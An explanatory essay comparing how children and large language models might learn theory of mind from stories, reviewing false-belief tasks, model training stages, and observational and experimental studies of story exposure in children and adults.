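# Do language models acquire social reasoning from fiction the way children might?

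## What children and language models could learn from stories

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel, including when it differs from what one knows. Children develop it in their early years and go on refining it, and people use it whenever they teach, bargain, tease or keep a secret. Stories often call for it because most plots involve someone who wants something or is mistaken about something. Psychologists have long suspected that hearing and reading stories makes people better at understanding one another, but they still disagree about how much.

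The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, including novels, and some have begun to write stories to shape how a model behaves. What a model could learn from a story, and how closely that resembles what a child could learn, depends on how each one learns.

### Understanding a mind and dealing honestly with it

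The usual test of theory of mind in young children is the false-belief task, which asks what someone will do or say when what they believe is no longer true. The best-known version, the Sally-Anne task, dates from 1985. In Hu, Sosa and Ullman's retelling (*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025), Sally puts her sandwich on the table, where both she and her sister Anne can see it, and leaves the room. Anne then moves the sandwich under the couch. The child has to say where the sandwich really is and where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

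A child who answers "under the couch" both times has understood the events but assumes Sally knows something she cannot know. If the child answers "under the couch" and then "on the table", they have distinguished where the object is from where Sally thinks it is. A related version uses a misleading container, such as a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find.

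These tasks test only a small part of theory of mind. Mar (2018), in *Evaluating whether stories can promote social cognition*, notes that researchers now use the term for all kinds of reasoning about thoughts, attitudes, emotions and motives. This includes perspective-taking, which means using theory of mind to answer or act from another's point of view.

Understanding what other people believe doesn't make anyone kind or truthful. Suppose Sally comes back and Anne, who wants the sandwich for herself, tells her that the dog ate it. To deceive Sally, Anne has to know that Sally didn't see the sandwich move, that she will look on the table and find it bare, and that she will believe the dog ate the sandwich. Anne's theory of mind works well, but here she lacks the social disposition, a tendency to act honestly or cooperatively, as distinct from the ability to understand others. A kinder but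 less perceptive sister might be glad to tell Sally where the sandwich is, but not realize that Sally doesn't know.

So a finding that stories improve the ability to understand other minds would not show that they improve the disposition to use it well. Mar lists moral, altruistic and tolerant behaviour as possible but distant results of reading, which should be smaller than any gain in understanding because they depend on it. Even that expectation assumes that people will put a better understanding of other minds to good use, which Anne did not.

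### Practice or knowledge

*The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience* (Mar and Oatley, 2008) argues that fiction simulates social life in two senses. First, readers have thoughts and feelings that match the events on the page, such as real fear of an invented murderer. Second, a story is a model, like those used to forecast the weather, that leaves out nearly everything and keeps the parts that drive what happens next. Mar and Oatley's example is a person harmed by someone they love. People want to be close to those they love, and they want to hit back when they have been hurt. Each tendency is easy to understand alone, but their combined effect is hard to foresee without working through a case, as novels do.

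Mar later separated two ways in which this could improve a reader, and set out what has to be true for each.

On the practice account (Mar's term is "social process"), following a story uses the same mental processes that people use to understand each other, and using them strengthens them. Oatley has compared this to a pilot training in a flight simulator. For the account to be right, stories must represent the social world well enough for these processes to apply, stories must engage the processes, and the processes must improve with use. Mar treats the first condition as fairly uncontroversial. The other two need checking for each ability and each group of people, because practice might help a four-year-old who is still acquiring an ability but do nothing for an adult who has had it for decades.

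According to the knowledge account ("social content"), stories carry information about people and situations, for instance that frustrated people often take their anger out on the wrong person. The account requires that stories contain such information, that readers learn it, and that they apply it outside the story. Children's books seem to meet the first condition. Mar cites one content analysis in which about 75% of storybooks contained mental-state language, meaning words and sentences about thinking, knowing, wanting and feeling, and another in which such references came roughly every three sentences. In 2018 he found no direct evidence that readers learn social information from stories, but a good deal of indirect evidence. Stories shift people's attitudes, and people pick up and retain falsehoods that experimenters plant in fiction. This last result complicates the hope of improving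 people with novels, since readers who can learn truths about human nature from a story can also learn falsehoods.

The practice and knowledge accounts are compatible, and the review article *Fiction* (2016) attributes the benefits of reading partly to the process of engaging with stories and partly to their contents. But practice should make a person quicker or more accurate at reading minds in general, including in situations unlike anything in the books, whereas knowledge should help mostly in situations the books cover. Mar also insists that the benefits come from narrative, whether or not it is invented, so a biography ought to work as well as a novel. A comparison of "fiction" with "non-fiction" that counts biographies and memoirs as non-fiction could therefore understate the effect of stories on readers, and possibly on models too.

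### How a language model learns from text

A language model predicts the next word. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, illustrate this with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. To estimate how likely "Call me Ishmael" is, an early language model would count how often "me" follows "call" in some collection of writing, compared with "you" or "the", and then how often "Ishmael" follows "me". Today's models instead use a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which can handle sequences that never occurred in its training text and draw on far more than the last word or two. They predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.

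Training a language model repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly so that the penalty would have been lower. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

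Developers do this in stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo a convenient specimen:

- Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. For Olmo 3 this took up to 5.9 trillion tokens.
- Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected text. Olmo's had 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The word has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training.
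- Post-training turns the result into an assistant, the character that the model plays when it talks with users. The model first imitates example conversations, then learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers, then earns rewards for good ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, under one per cent of the pretraining figure.

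Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, chosen dataset. Developers use it during post-training, and researchers use it on finished models to study how particular texts affect them.

Stories can be included at any of these points. People outside the companies mostly don't know how many are included during pretraining. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only three met their standard for disclosing which domains the text came from.

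Training in stages also complicates any test of what a model has learned, because a model's answers may not reflect the information it represents internally. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models with their post-trained versions using probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a network's internal states. The probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when some statements contained a "not". Several models that had only been pretrained did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. On a second task, telling human from AI writing, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the probes could still find the relevant information. A model that fails a false-belief question may therefore still represent the relevant information, and a change in its answers after post-training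 is weak evidence about what it learned from novels.

### One word, two routes

Here is a story with its last word missing.

*Ruth hid the chocolate in the piano and went out to post a letter. While she was gone, Daniel moved it to the oven. Ruth came home, wanting some chocolate, and went straight to the …*

The next word is "piano", because Ruth last saw the chocolate there and doesn't know that Daniel has moved it to the oven. To predict the word, a model needs a record of what Ruth last saw that is separate from the facts and doesn't change when Daniel moves the chocolate. General knowledge about chocolate would suggest somewhere in the kitchen, and knowledge of where the chocolate is would suggest the oven. Training penalises a model more for giving "piano" a probability of 0.2 than for giving it 0.9, then adjusts the model in ways that would have raised that probability. This is the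 best argument that fiction could teach theory of mind to a next-word predictor, because stories contain many sentences that a system will predict badly if it doesn't track the characters' beliefs.

However, a model could answer "piano" without representing anyone's beliefs. "Ruth" and "piano" appear together in the first sentence, and "oven" appears next to "Daniel", so a rule such as "when a character goes to find a thing, choose the place mentioned alongside that character" gives "piano". So does "choose the first hiding place". Such rules would work well on many stories of this type and on the Sally-Anne task. A model might also have largely memorized the answer to the Sally-Anne task, because psychologists have described it in print so often.

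Researchers sometimes test for self-recognition by putting a red dot on an animal's or a child's forehead and watching whether they touch their own head when they look in a mirror. Hu and colleagues point out that an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but nobody would learn anything from this about self-recognition in robots or children.

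The training penalty depends only on the probability the model gives the word, so it is the same for both routes when they make the same prediction. But suppose Daniel rings Ruth at the post office to say that he has moved the chocolate. Ruth now goes to the oven, while both surface rules still give "piano". If the training text holds enough stories in which the surface rules fail, tracking what each character knows will give a lower penalty than following those rules. Whether real collections of text hold enough of these stories is an empirical question. Most words in a novel follow from grammar and topic, and only a few depend on who knows what.

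One altered story would not settle the question either, since a model could learn another rule about telephone calls. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation behind them, and attribute much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models to researchers not saying which they mean. The distinction is sound but harder to apply in practice. People use shortcuts too, and a set of rules that worked for every variation anyone could devise would be hard to tell from theory of mind.

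If Ruth asks Daniel whether he has seen the chocolate, he might lie and say he hasn't. To predict that reply, a model needs to register that Daniel knows where the chocolate is, that Ruth doesn't, and that he doesn't want her to find out. In a story where Daniel is honest, the model should instead predict that he confesses. Pretraining penalises errors in both stories by the same formula, so it can improve a model's predictions of honest and dishonest characters alike. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), who want developers to train models on values from the start, describe the result as a mixture of personas, any of which can appear in the right context. If stories influence how honest the assistant is, they probably do so by affecting which sort of character it resembles, and a better grasp of Ruth's beliefs would not have that effect.

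### Where the comparison with children strains

The most obvious difference is the quantity of language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five, and that even a well-read 20-year-old has encountered at most about 400 million. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists Frank's range alongside two others for the same age, 10 to 35 million and 15 to 55 million, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. The differences between these estimates are tiny compared with the gap between children and models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is between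 half a million and five million times what a five-year-old has heard. The ratio in words is somewhat lower, since a token is often only part of a word. The gap has widened since Frank put it at three to five orders of magnitude.

With a gap of that size, a model may do well on theory of mind tests simply because it has read some version of nearly every social situation that anyone has written down, which no child has. And if a child gains something from a few hundred picture books, the same books might make no detectable difference to a model.

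Word counts also make the comparison look more valid than it is, because they treat a heard word and a processed token as equivalent. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cautions that people encounter language in a rich context, while a text model gets only the text. Frank notes that children see, hear and handle the things words refer to, and that much of the speech they hear comes in exchanges they help to steer. Children may also start with some inborn grasp of objects and agents, in which case stories would refine an existing ability in a child but have to build it from nothing in a model.

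Other researchers put even more weight on the manner of learning. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* summarises a framework in which children outpace AI at language because of how they learn rather than how much information they receive. Gert Westermann, a co-author quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, stresses the child's active part in a rich social and physical world. Both pieces are about language in general, and theory of mind might be different, though it would be surprising if taking part mattered less for learning about people than for learning language.

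A child who is read a story gets more than the text a language model is trained on. The parent stops to ask why the bear is sad, then corrects a wrong answer or laughs. The child also knows this parent, has been sad, and has made a brother sad. If children who are read many stories later do better on false-belief tasks, the talk around the book may be part of the reason, and pretraining on the book's text leaves that talk out.

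A child who lies to a friend may lose the friend, but a model in pretraining has nothing comparable to lose. Pretraining penalises every wrong prediction by the same formula, whether the model missed a comma or a betrayal. Aydin and colleagues argue that empathy, trust and reciprocity come from taking part in interactions, which a model in pretraining only observes from outside. This is a premise of their proposal, and they report no experiment to test it. If they are right, there is more reason to doubt that stories can instil social dispositions than that they can teach social abilities, since one can learn a lot about betrayal by reading. Post-training narrows the gap a little, because the model produces answers and is rewarded for them, though a reward is still very different from a friendship. Frank suggested in 2023 that this "interaction training" probably explained why chatbots respond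 appropriately in conversation.

### What "the way children might" has to mean

Taken strictly, the phrase asks whether a model goes through what a child goes through with a story, and the answer is no before anyone runs a test. Taken loosely, it asks only whether a model that has read stories can pass a false-belief task, and a memorised answer would be enough for that. A version worth testing lies in between. It treats "the way children might" as a claim about what changes when the stories change, and leaves aside whether a network and a brain do the same thing inside. It has four parts, and each could turn out false:

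1. Stories do the work. With the total amount of text held equal, a model that gets more narrative ends up with better theory of mind than a model that gets more of something else.
2. The gain shows on a held-out evaluation, meaning a test whose situations do not resemble the training data, and it survives in cases where surface cues point to the wrong answer.
3. The gain depends on minds. If researchers keep the plots and most of the vocabulary but remove the mistaken beliefs and the mental-state language, it should shrink. A gain that spreads to unfamiliar situations would favour the practice account, and one confined to situations the stories covered would favour the knowledge account.
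4. Disposition gets a measurement of its own, such as whether the model tells the truth when a lie would serve it better. A model could meet the first three conditions and still behave like Anne.

The same four conditions can be applied to children, with narrative exposure (how much story material a child has taken in) in place of training text. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means we can't assume that children learn social reasoning from fiction without evidence that they do. If stories turn out to do little for children's theory of mind, then a model that gains a great deal from them is learning differently from children.

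## Observational studies of story exposure and understanding other minds

Much of the evidence that stories help children understand other people comes from observational studies. Researchers estimate each person's exposure to stories, test their theory of mind, and check whether the two are correlated. The researchers don't assign the stories, so children who hear many of them may also differ from other children in vocabulary, parents or genes.

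### What parents recognise on a list

In *Exposure to media and theory-of-mind development in preschoolers*, Mar, Tackett and Moore (2009) tested 55 children in Toronto, aged four to six. They needed to estimate each child's exposure to stories, but some parents will exaggerate if asked how often they read aloud, because they know they are supposed to read to their children.

Mar and colleagues gave parents checklists. One listed 70 children's authors, such as Beatrix Potter, along with 32 names of people who weren't children's authors. Another mixed 63 real titles with 29 invented ones, including *Terry Toad*. Parents ticked what they recognised, knowing that some entries were false, and the researchers subtracted the wrong ticks from the right ones. Similar lists covered children's films and television. In earlier research, checklists of this kind predicted outcomes better than people's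 own estimates of their reading, and about as well as daily diaries. But they record what a parent recognises, which is only a proxy for what the child has heard, and they miss any stories read at nursery.

The children then did five theory of mind tasks:

- choosing a snack for a man whose tastes differ from the child's own (96% passed)
- predicting where a girl will look for her cat when she and the child disagree about where it is (85%)
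- recognising that someone who has never looked inside a box doesn't know what it holds (78%)
- saying what someone will expect to find in a Band-Aid box that really contains a toy pig (58%)
- recognising that a boy who hides his feelings after other children laugh at him is sadder than he looks (65%)

Age, gender, vocabulary and family income together accounted for 27% of the variation in scores. The researchers then added each kind of exposure separately.

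| What the parent recognised | Standardised coefficient | Extra variation explained | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's storybooks | 0.30 | 7 points | Yes |
| Children's films | 0.30 | 9 points | Yes |
| Children's television | 0.19 | 3 points | No |
| Books for adults | 0.09 | 1 point | No |

A coefficient of 0.30 is modest. If two children match on all four controls but one child's parent scored a standard deviation higher on the storybook lists, that child would pass about a third of a task more on average.

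Parents' ability to recognise authors who write for adults, such as Umberto Eco, did not predict their child's theory of mind, although parents who did well on this list tended to do well on the storybook list too. This suggests that the storybook score did not merely reflect how much the parents themselves read.

The television result is harder to interpret. Mar and colleagues suggest that parents may watch films with their children but leave them to watch television alone, or that short episodes and commercials make a story harder to follow. But with only 55 children, the gap between 0.30 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance.

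### The words in the book and the talk around it

Children's books offer many chances to practise reasoning about other minds. In *Media exposure and preschoolers' social-cognitive development*, Lenhart and Richter (2024) describe a study in which Cassidy and colleagues (1998) recorded the books that American middle-class parents had read to 47 preschoolers. About a third of the books contained a false belief. Dyer, Shatz and Wellman (2000) analysed 90 books and found situational irony in roughly a third of them. The mental-state words were also varied, with every second one introducing a new type of reference. But these counts only show what the books contain, and a child can enjoy *Little Red Riding Hood* without understanding that the girl thinks the wolf is her grandmother.

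In *Mind what mother says* (2007), Slaughter, Peterson and Mackintosh had mothers narrate wordless storybooks to their preschoolers and analysed the mothers' language. The first study had 30 children with an average age of three years and nine months. Children did better on theory of mind tasks if their mothers explained thoughts, gave causes for them or contrasted them. Simple mentions of thinking, such as "he thinks it's in the basket", were not related to the scores. Adding "because he didn't see her take it" would give a cause.

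The same pattern appeared in 24 slightly older children. Among 24 autistic children, scores correlated with explanatory talk about emotions instead. If this is right, counting mental-state words is a poor way to measure how much a picture book or a model's training data could teach about minds. Sentences that connect a belief to its cause may matter more.

But mothers may also explain more to children who can follow an explanation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Mothers' Mental State Talk and 3- to 5-Year-Old Children's Theory of Mind*, found that mothers of older children talked less about what characters wanted and more about what characters thought. The mothers seem to have been adapting at least partly to their children.

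Adrián and colleagues (2005) studied both reading and talk in 34 parent-child pairs. Four- and five-year-olds whose parents read to them more often did better on a false-belief task. van der Kleij, Apperly and colleagues (2022), in *Reading fiction and reading minds in early adolescence*, give the correlation as 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mar and colleagues criticise the 2005 study for relying on parents' own reports and a single task, and for not controlling for the child's age or the family's income. Lenhart and Richter report that it did control for parental education and the child's verbal mental age, and that the relationship remained.

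### Smaller effects in Germany, none in Indonesia

Lenhart and Richter tested 114 children aged three to six at seven German preschools, using the same five kinds of task. They asked parents directly about books, audiobooks and screens. Age, gender, language skills and both parents' education explained 37% of the variation in theory of mind. The number of children's books at home, the frequency of shared reading, the frequency of audiobook listening and total audio listening each explained another 2–3% when added separately. Television and film exposure did not explain significantly more of the variation.

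All four positive results were only just statistically significant, and the study tested seven kinds of exposure against two outcomes, so any one of the four could be a fluke. The total number of books in the home did not predict children's scores. Like the result for adult authors in Toronto, this seems to support a specific effect of children's books, but the margins of error for the two kinds of book overlap almost completely, so the study can't really distinguish them.

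The second outcome was the comprehension of mental verbs. Children heard a story in 12 episodes and, after each one, chose between two verbs, such as "know" and "guess", to describe the character's state of mind. With the controls included, no kind of story exposure predicted how well they did. This result fits poorly with the idea that children learn about minds by picking up mental-state language from books. Lenhart and Richter suggest that stories let children put themselves in a character's place, but that children learn the finer differences between knowing and believing from real situations in which those differences matter.

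In *The Effect of Reading Storybooks on the Development of Theory of Mind*, Rusli (2021) found no significant relationship between theory of mind and the time parents reported reading to their children, among 145 Indonesian children aged four and five. The correlation, calculated without control variables, was 0.11, with a margin of error from roughly −0.05 to 0.27. That range includes both zero and the uncorrected correlation of 0.21 between shared reading and theory of mind in the German sample. The measures were also coarse. Nearly all the children passed the two easiest tasks, and 91 of the 145 families fell into a single band of reading time, up to seven hours a week. The result is therefore compatible with a small effect but makes a large one unlikely.

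### Children who read for themselves

Older children choose their own books, and researchers can follow them for years. Van der Kleij and colleagues asked 236 children in Birmingham, England, how often they read fiction and non-fiction. At 13, the children took a theory of mind test in which they watched clips from a silent comedy and explained why the characters acted as they did. Those who read more fiction at 13 gave better explanations, even after the researchers controlled for verbal ability, reading comprehension and motivation to read. Those who read more non-fiction did not. But how often children read fiction at 11 did not predict their theory of mind at 13, as it should have if reading builds the ability over time.

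A longer follow-up had similar results. In *Longitudinal development of theory of mind in adolescence*, van der Kleij, Devine and colleagues (2025) assessed 234 children five times between the ages of 12 and a half and 16. Reading experience predicted later theory of mind, and theory of mind predicted later reading, but both relationships disappeared once the researchers controlled for verbal ability, gender and parental education. Hamilton and colleagues (2021) had reported something similar in children aged 9 to 12. The correlation between recognising authors and theory of mind fell from 0.32 to 0.16, and was no longer significant, when they controlled for verbal ability.

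Two other recent studies measured how well children understand stories rather than how many they have read. *Reciprocal association between theory of mind and reading comprehension* (2025) followed 159 children aged 8 to 10 for a year and found links in both directions between theory of mind and comprehension of narrative text, but not expository text. *How Does Mind Reading Affect Story Reading Across Elementary School?* (2025), a study of 344 Chinese children, found that theory of mind contributed to narrative comprehension after controlling for ten other variables. Children who understand people better seem to get more out of stories, which would produce a correlation between the two even if stories did not improve their understanding of people.

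### Adults, and a shrinking correlation

Researchers usually measure adults' exposure to fiction with a checklist of authors. They compare the scores with either a test in which people match photographs of eyes to words for mental states or a questionnaire on which people rate their own empathy. In 2006, Mar and colleagues studied 94 adults and found a correlation of 0.34 between fiction reading and scores on the eyes test, after controlling for other variables.

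Later estimates are lower. In *Leisure reading and social cognition* (2017), Mumper and Gerrig pooled 30 studies and found small correlations, which were larger for fiction than for non-fiction. Their figures for fiction were 0.07 with empathy and 0.21 with theory of mind, according to Wimmer, Currie and colleagues in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (2024), though van der Kleij and colleagues cite the second as 0.17. Wimmer and colleagues themselves pooled 114 studies of many mental abilities, with more than 30,000 participants. They found a correlation of 0.09 between lifetime fiction reading and theory of mind, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation between people. For empathy, the correlation was 0.11.

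Some individual studies find no link between reading fiction and social cognition. In *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach*, Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2021) studied 150 students and found no evidence that those who read more fiction had better social or moral cognition. *The impact of fiction reading* (2023) also reports no association between lifetime fiction exposure and social outcomes, in a fairly small sample. Studies of this size will often miss a true correlation near 0.1.

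The correlation between fiction reading and verbal ability matters most for interpreting the adult evidence. In the 2024 analysis it was 0.43, while the correlation between fiction reading and theory of mind was 0.09. Verbal ability could account for that entire 0.09 if it correlated with theory of mind at only about 0.21, because 0.43 × 0.21 is about 0.09. The pooled figures are raw correlations, so they can't rule this out.

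### Helpfulness and moral judgement

Few of these studies measured social disposition. *Shared reading is associated with fewer emotional/behavioral problems and better prosocial behavior* covers more than 21,000 preschoolers in western China. Children with richer shared reading had fewer problems and were more likely to show adequate prosocial behaviour, such as helping and sharing. The association held after controlling for income, lifestyle and parents' mental health, and it was much stronger above a certain level of shared reading. In a smaller Israeli study by Aram and Aviram (2009), teachers rated children as more empathetic and better adjusted if their mothers were good at choosing children's fiction, even after controlling for the mothers' education.

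These results are encouraging, but parents who read with a child every evening also give the child a lot of calm attention, which might explain some of the association. Teachers' ratings of empathy don't test whether children tell the truth when lying would benefit them. In adults, Wimmer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between fiction reading and moral cognition, which they could not distinguish from zero.

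### Language without stories

Language could link stories to theory of mind in more than one way. Young children with better language skills tend to do better on theory of mind tasks. Van der Kleij and colleagues, citing the meta-analysis by Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007), describe this relationship as weak to moderate.

Late access to language is a sharper test of whether language helps children understand other minds than ordinary differences in vocabulary are. Deaf children born to hearing parents often learn sign language late, so they miss both everyday conversation about people and bedtime stories. Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied learners of a new sign language and concluded that language promotes false-belief understanding. Mar and colleagues cite this work as a reason to control for vocabulary. The study is good evidence that children need language to develop theory of mind,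 but it doesn't isolate the effect of stories, since conversation might work just as well.

*Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task* (Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska, 2026) compared 41 Turkish women who were illiterate or had only just begun to read with 35 literate women of similar age. The experimenters read two stories aloud and asked what one character believed about another character's belief. In one story, a boy secretly sees his sister move his chocolate, and the listener has to say where the sister thinks he will look. Under the traditional scoring, the literate women averaged 81% and the others about 21%. Reading fluency accounted for 49% of the variation in scores.

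It's doubtful how much of this enormous difference concerns theory of mind. The traditional score also required correct answers to control questions about plain facts, such as where the chocolate was now. The women with little or no literacy answered only 46% of these correctly, compared with 95% for the literate women. The literate women also had an average of 17 years of schooling, while the others had about six months of a literacy course. Someone unused to classroom-style questions about a story may fail for reasons unrelated to understanding beliefs.

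### What else could produce the correlation

**Income and education.** The Toronto and German studies both controlled for family background, though imperfectly. Most of the Toronto families were well off, so income may have varied too little to show its effect. *Impact of shared storybook reading on child development*, a Japanese study of 36,866 mother-child pairs, found that children whose parents read to them more often scored higher in every domain of a questionnaire that covers movement as well as communication. Picture books are unlikely to improve a toddler's motor skills, so frequent reading is probably in part a sign of a home where children do well generally.

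**Shared genes.** Parents who find people interesting may buy more storybooks and also pass on genes that help their children understand people. None of the studies above separates the effect of the books from the effect of the genes. The adult-author checklist in Toronto counts against an inherited love of reading as the explanation, but not against an inherited interest in people, which might lead parents to buy children's stories in particular. Comparing adopted children with children raised by their biological parents would help, as would studying twins.

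Slaughter and colleagues' findings suggest that conversation with parents could explain the link between story exposure and theory of mind. Lenhart and Richter expected the same, but how often parents discussed books with their children did not predict theory of mind. This is a weak test, because they didn't ask whether the discussions were about minds. German children often listen to audiobooks alone, yet audiobooks predicted theory of mind about as well as shared reading did. If that holds up, stories may contribute to theory of mind without a parent there to explain them, which is closer to the situation of a language model in pretraining.

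**Children's own choices.** A socially perceptive child might ask for more stories, which could produce a correlation even if stories don't improve social understanding. Mar and colleagues reply that four-year-olds can't buy books, mostly can't read them, and depend on adults to grant their requests. This is a fair point about preschoolers but a weak one about teenagers. Even with preschoolers, most parents will read more to a child who listens than to one who loses interest.

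Vocabulary is the strongest rival explanation for older children and adults, but it is difficult to control for. Storybooks teach words, and words may help children think about minds, so holding vocabulary constant could remove part of the effect of stories. If a study doesn't control for vocabulary, its estimate of that effect will include differences that verbal children would have shown anyway. The preschool results hold when vocabulary is controlled for, but most of the teenage results do not. This could mean that stories matter mainly while theory of mind is still forming, or that the preschool studies missed a confound. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to assign children to hear particular stories.

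## Experiments on whether stories improve theory of mind in people

If researchers randomly assign children to hear different stories, the groups should start out with similar parents, vocabularies and genes. If one group later does better on theory of mind tasks, something the researchers did probably caused the difference. But a half-hour session might include a story, a new kind of sentence and a chat with a friendly adult, so a useful experiment also has to separate their effects.

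### Spelling out what the characters think

In 2004, Peskin and Astington tested whether adding mental-state language to picture books helps four-year-olds. If a picture shows a hen walking past a fox hiding behind a tree, for example, the text could add that the hen doesn't know the fox is there. *Emotional state talk and emotion understanding* (Grazzani Gavazzi and Ornaghi, 2011) summarises the experiment. For four weeks, at home and at school, one group of children heard books to which the researchers had added a lot of this language. A control group heard the same books without the additions, though most of the stories still required children to think about different perspectives.

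The children who heard the extra words used more of them when telling stories themselves, but didn't understand them significantly better. Their scores on false-belief tasks rose, but not significantly more than the control group's. The control group did better on tasks that required an explanation.

This fits the practice account, since a child who isn't told what the hen knows has to work it out. It also suggests that people who write stories to teach theory of mind to children or language models shouldn't assume that spelling out every thought will help. But both groups heard stories, so the experiment can't show whether the stories helped. Four-year-olds get better at false-belief tasks anyway, and some will start passing them within a month.

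### The grammar of other people's beliefs

The sentence "She thinks it's her book" can be true even if the book is mine. Here, "it's her book" is a complement clause, a statement inside a larger sentence that gives someone's view of that statement. English speakers rely on such sentences to describe mistaken beliefs, and several researchers have tested whether practising them helps children reason about those beliefs.

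Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, gave young German-speaking children three training sessions. Some of the sessions used deceptive objects, which look like one thing and turn out to be another. The results depended on what came with the objects:

- Children who saw the objects with hardly any talk did not improve.
- Children improved if an adult talked about the different ways of seeing the objects, even without mental-state terms.
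- Children who practised complement clauses without any deceptive objects also improved.
- Children who got the objects, the talk and the complement clauses improved more than those who got only the objects and the talk.

Grammar and conversation each seemed to help, and neither required a story.

Hale and Tager-Flusberg, also in 2003, trained English-speaking three- and four-year-olds on complement clauses, false-belief tasks themselves, or relative clauses such as "the boy who has a hat". The children trained on complement clauses or false-belief tasks improved significantly, but those trained on relative clauses did not.

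In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues describe flaws in both studies. The final tests contained complement clauses, for example when they asked children what they had thought was in a box before it was opened, so the training may have helped children understand the question rather than the belief. Lohmann and Tomasello's conversation group was supposed to hear no complement clauses, but it seems to have heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's training was supposed to use complement clauses, but most of its sentences quoted speech directly ("The boy says, 'I kissed Grover'") and only two contained true complement clauses.

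Boeg Thomsen and colleagues ran a better-controlled version with 76 English three-year-olds, who had eight sessions over four weeks. All the children handled deceptive objects, looked through peephole books and watched hiding games in a doll's house. Only the adult's wording differed between groups. One group heard simple sentences ("This is a deer"), another heard complement clauses introduced in the first person ("I say that this is a deer"), and the last heard them introduced in the third person ("He says that this is a deer"). The false-belief tests contained no complement clauses.

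The first-person group improved significantly more than the group that heard simple sentences. The third-person group did not differ reliably from either. Everyone did the same activities, so this is good evidence that some sentences help. It is weaker support for the idea that fiction helps, because narrators in fiction usually report characters' thoughts in the third person.

Researchers still disagree about why complement clauses help. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes several explanations. Complement clauses might simply be a sign of advanced language. They might be common in conversations that teach children about minds, or their structure might help a child keep two views of the same situation apart. Since Boeg Thomsen and colleagues assigned the sentences at random and kept the activities the same, their result counts against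 the first explanation.

Peskin and Astington, by contrast, found no clear advantage from extra mental-state language. One difference is that the children in their study listened to a book, whereas Boeg Thomsen's were busy with objects and hiding games that gave the sentences a purpose. In a study by San Juan and Astington, children watched training videos in two sessions and got no better at answering false-belief questions, although their eye movements suggested some gain. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues suspect that their answers didn't improve because the training was passive and brief.

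### The same stories, with and without conversation

Grazzani Gavazzi and Ornaghi designed an experiment to separate the effects of listening and talking. They assigned 100 children from preschools in and around Milan, aged about three to five, to two groups. Twice a week for two months, all the children listened in small groups to stories about a shark and a dolphin. The stories contained many emotion words. In one, the dolphin bursts the shark's ball, the shark gets angry, and the two argue and then make up.

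After each story, half the children spent 12 to 15 minutes talking about a word from it. An adult might repeat a sentence containing "scared", ask what the word reminded them of, and encourage them to finish the sentence "I get scared when …". The other half played with jigsaws and building toys, which the researchers had chosen because they were unlikely to lead to talk about the story.

The children who talked did better afterwards on understanding words for inner states and on a test of emotions. This test covers abilities from recognising facial expressions to understanding how someone's beliefs affect what they feel. *Shared book reading and promoting social and emotional competences in educational settings* describes a similar experiment in which 70 children aged three and four heard 16 stories with words for thinking as well as feeling. Again, the children who talked about the words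 did better on language and emotions.

In both experiments the stories were the same for everyone, so the stories alone can't explain the difference. But the children who talked also got more attention from an adult, and the outcomes were about emotions and vocabulary rather than false beliefs.

*Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour* reports a study of 91 children aged nine and ten. One group had four 50-minute sessions of stories, activities and conversation about mental states, while the control group discussed physical events. The children who talked about minds made more progress on advanced theory of mind tasks. Because both groups had conversations with an adult, that attention alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

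The same review describes a programme for 72 children aged eight and nine, who read short stories and discussed the characters' mental states over four sessions. Afterwards they scored 0.79 standard deviations higher than the control group, which would put the average trained child above nearly four in five untrained children. The trained group was still ahead two months later.

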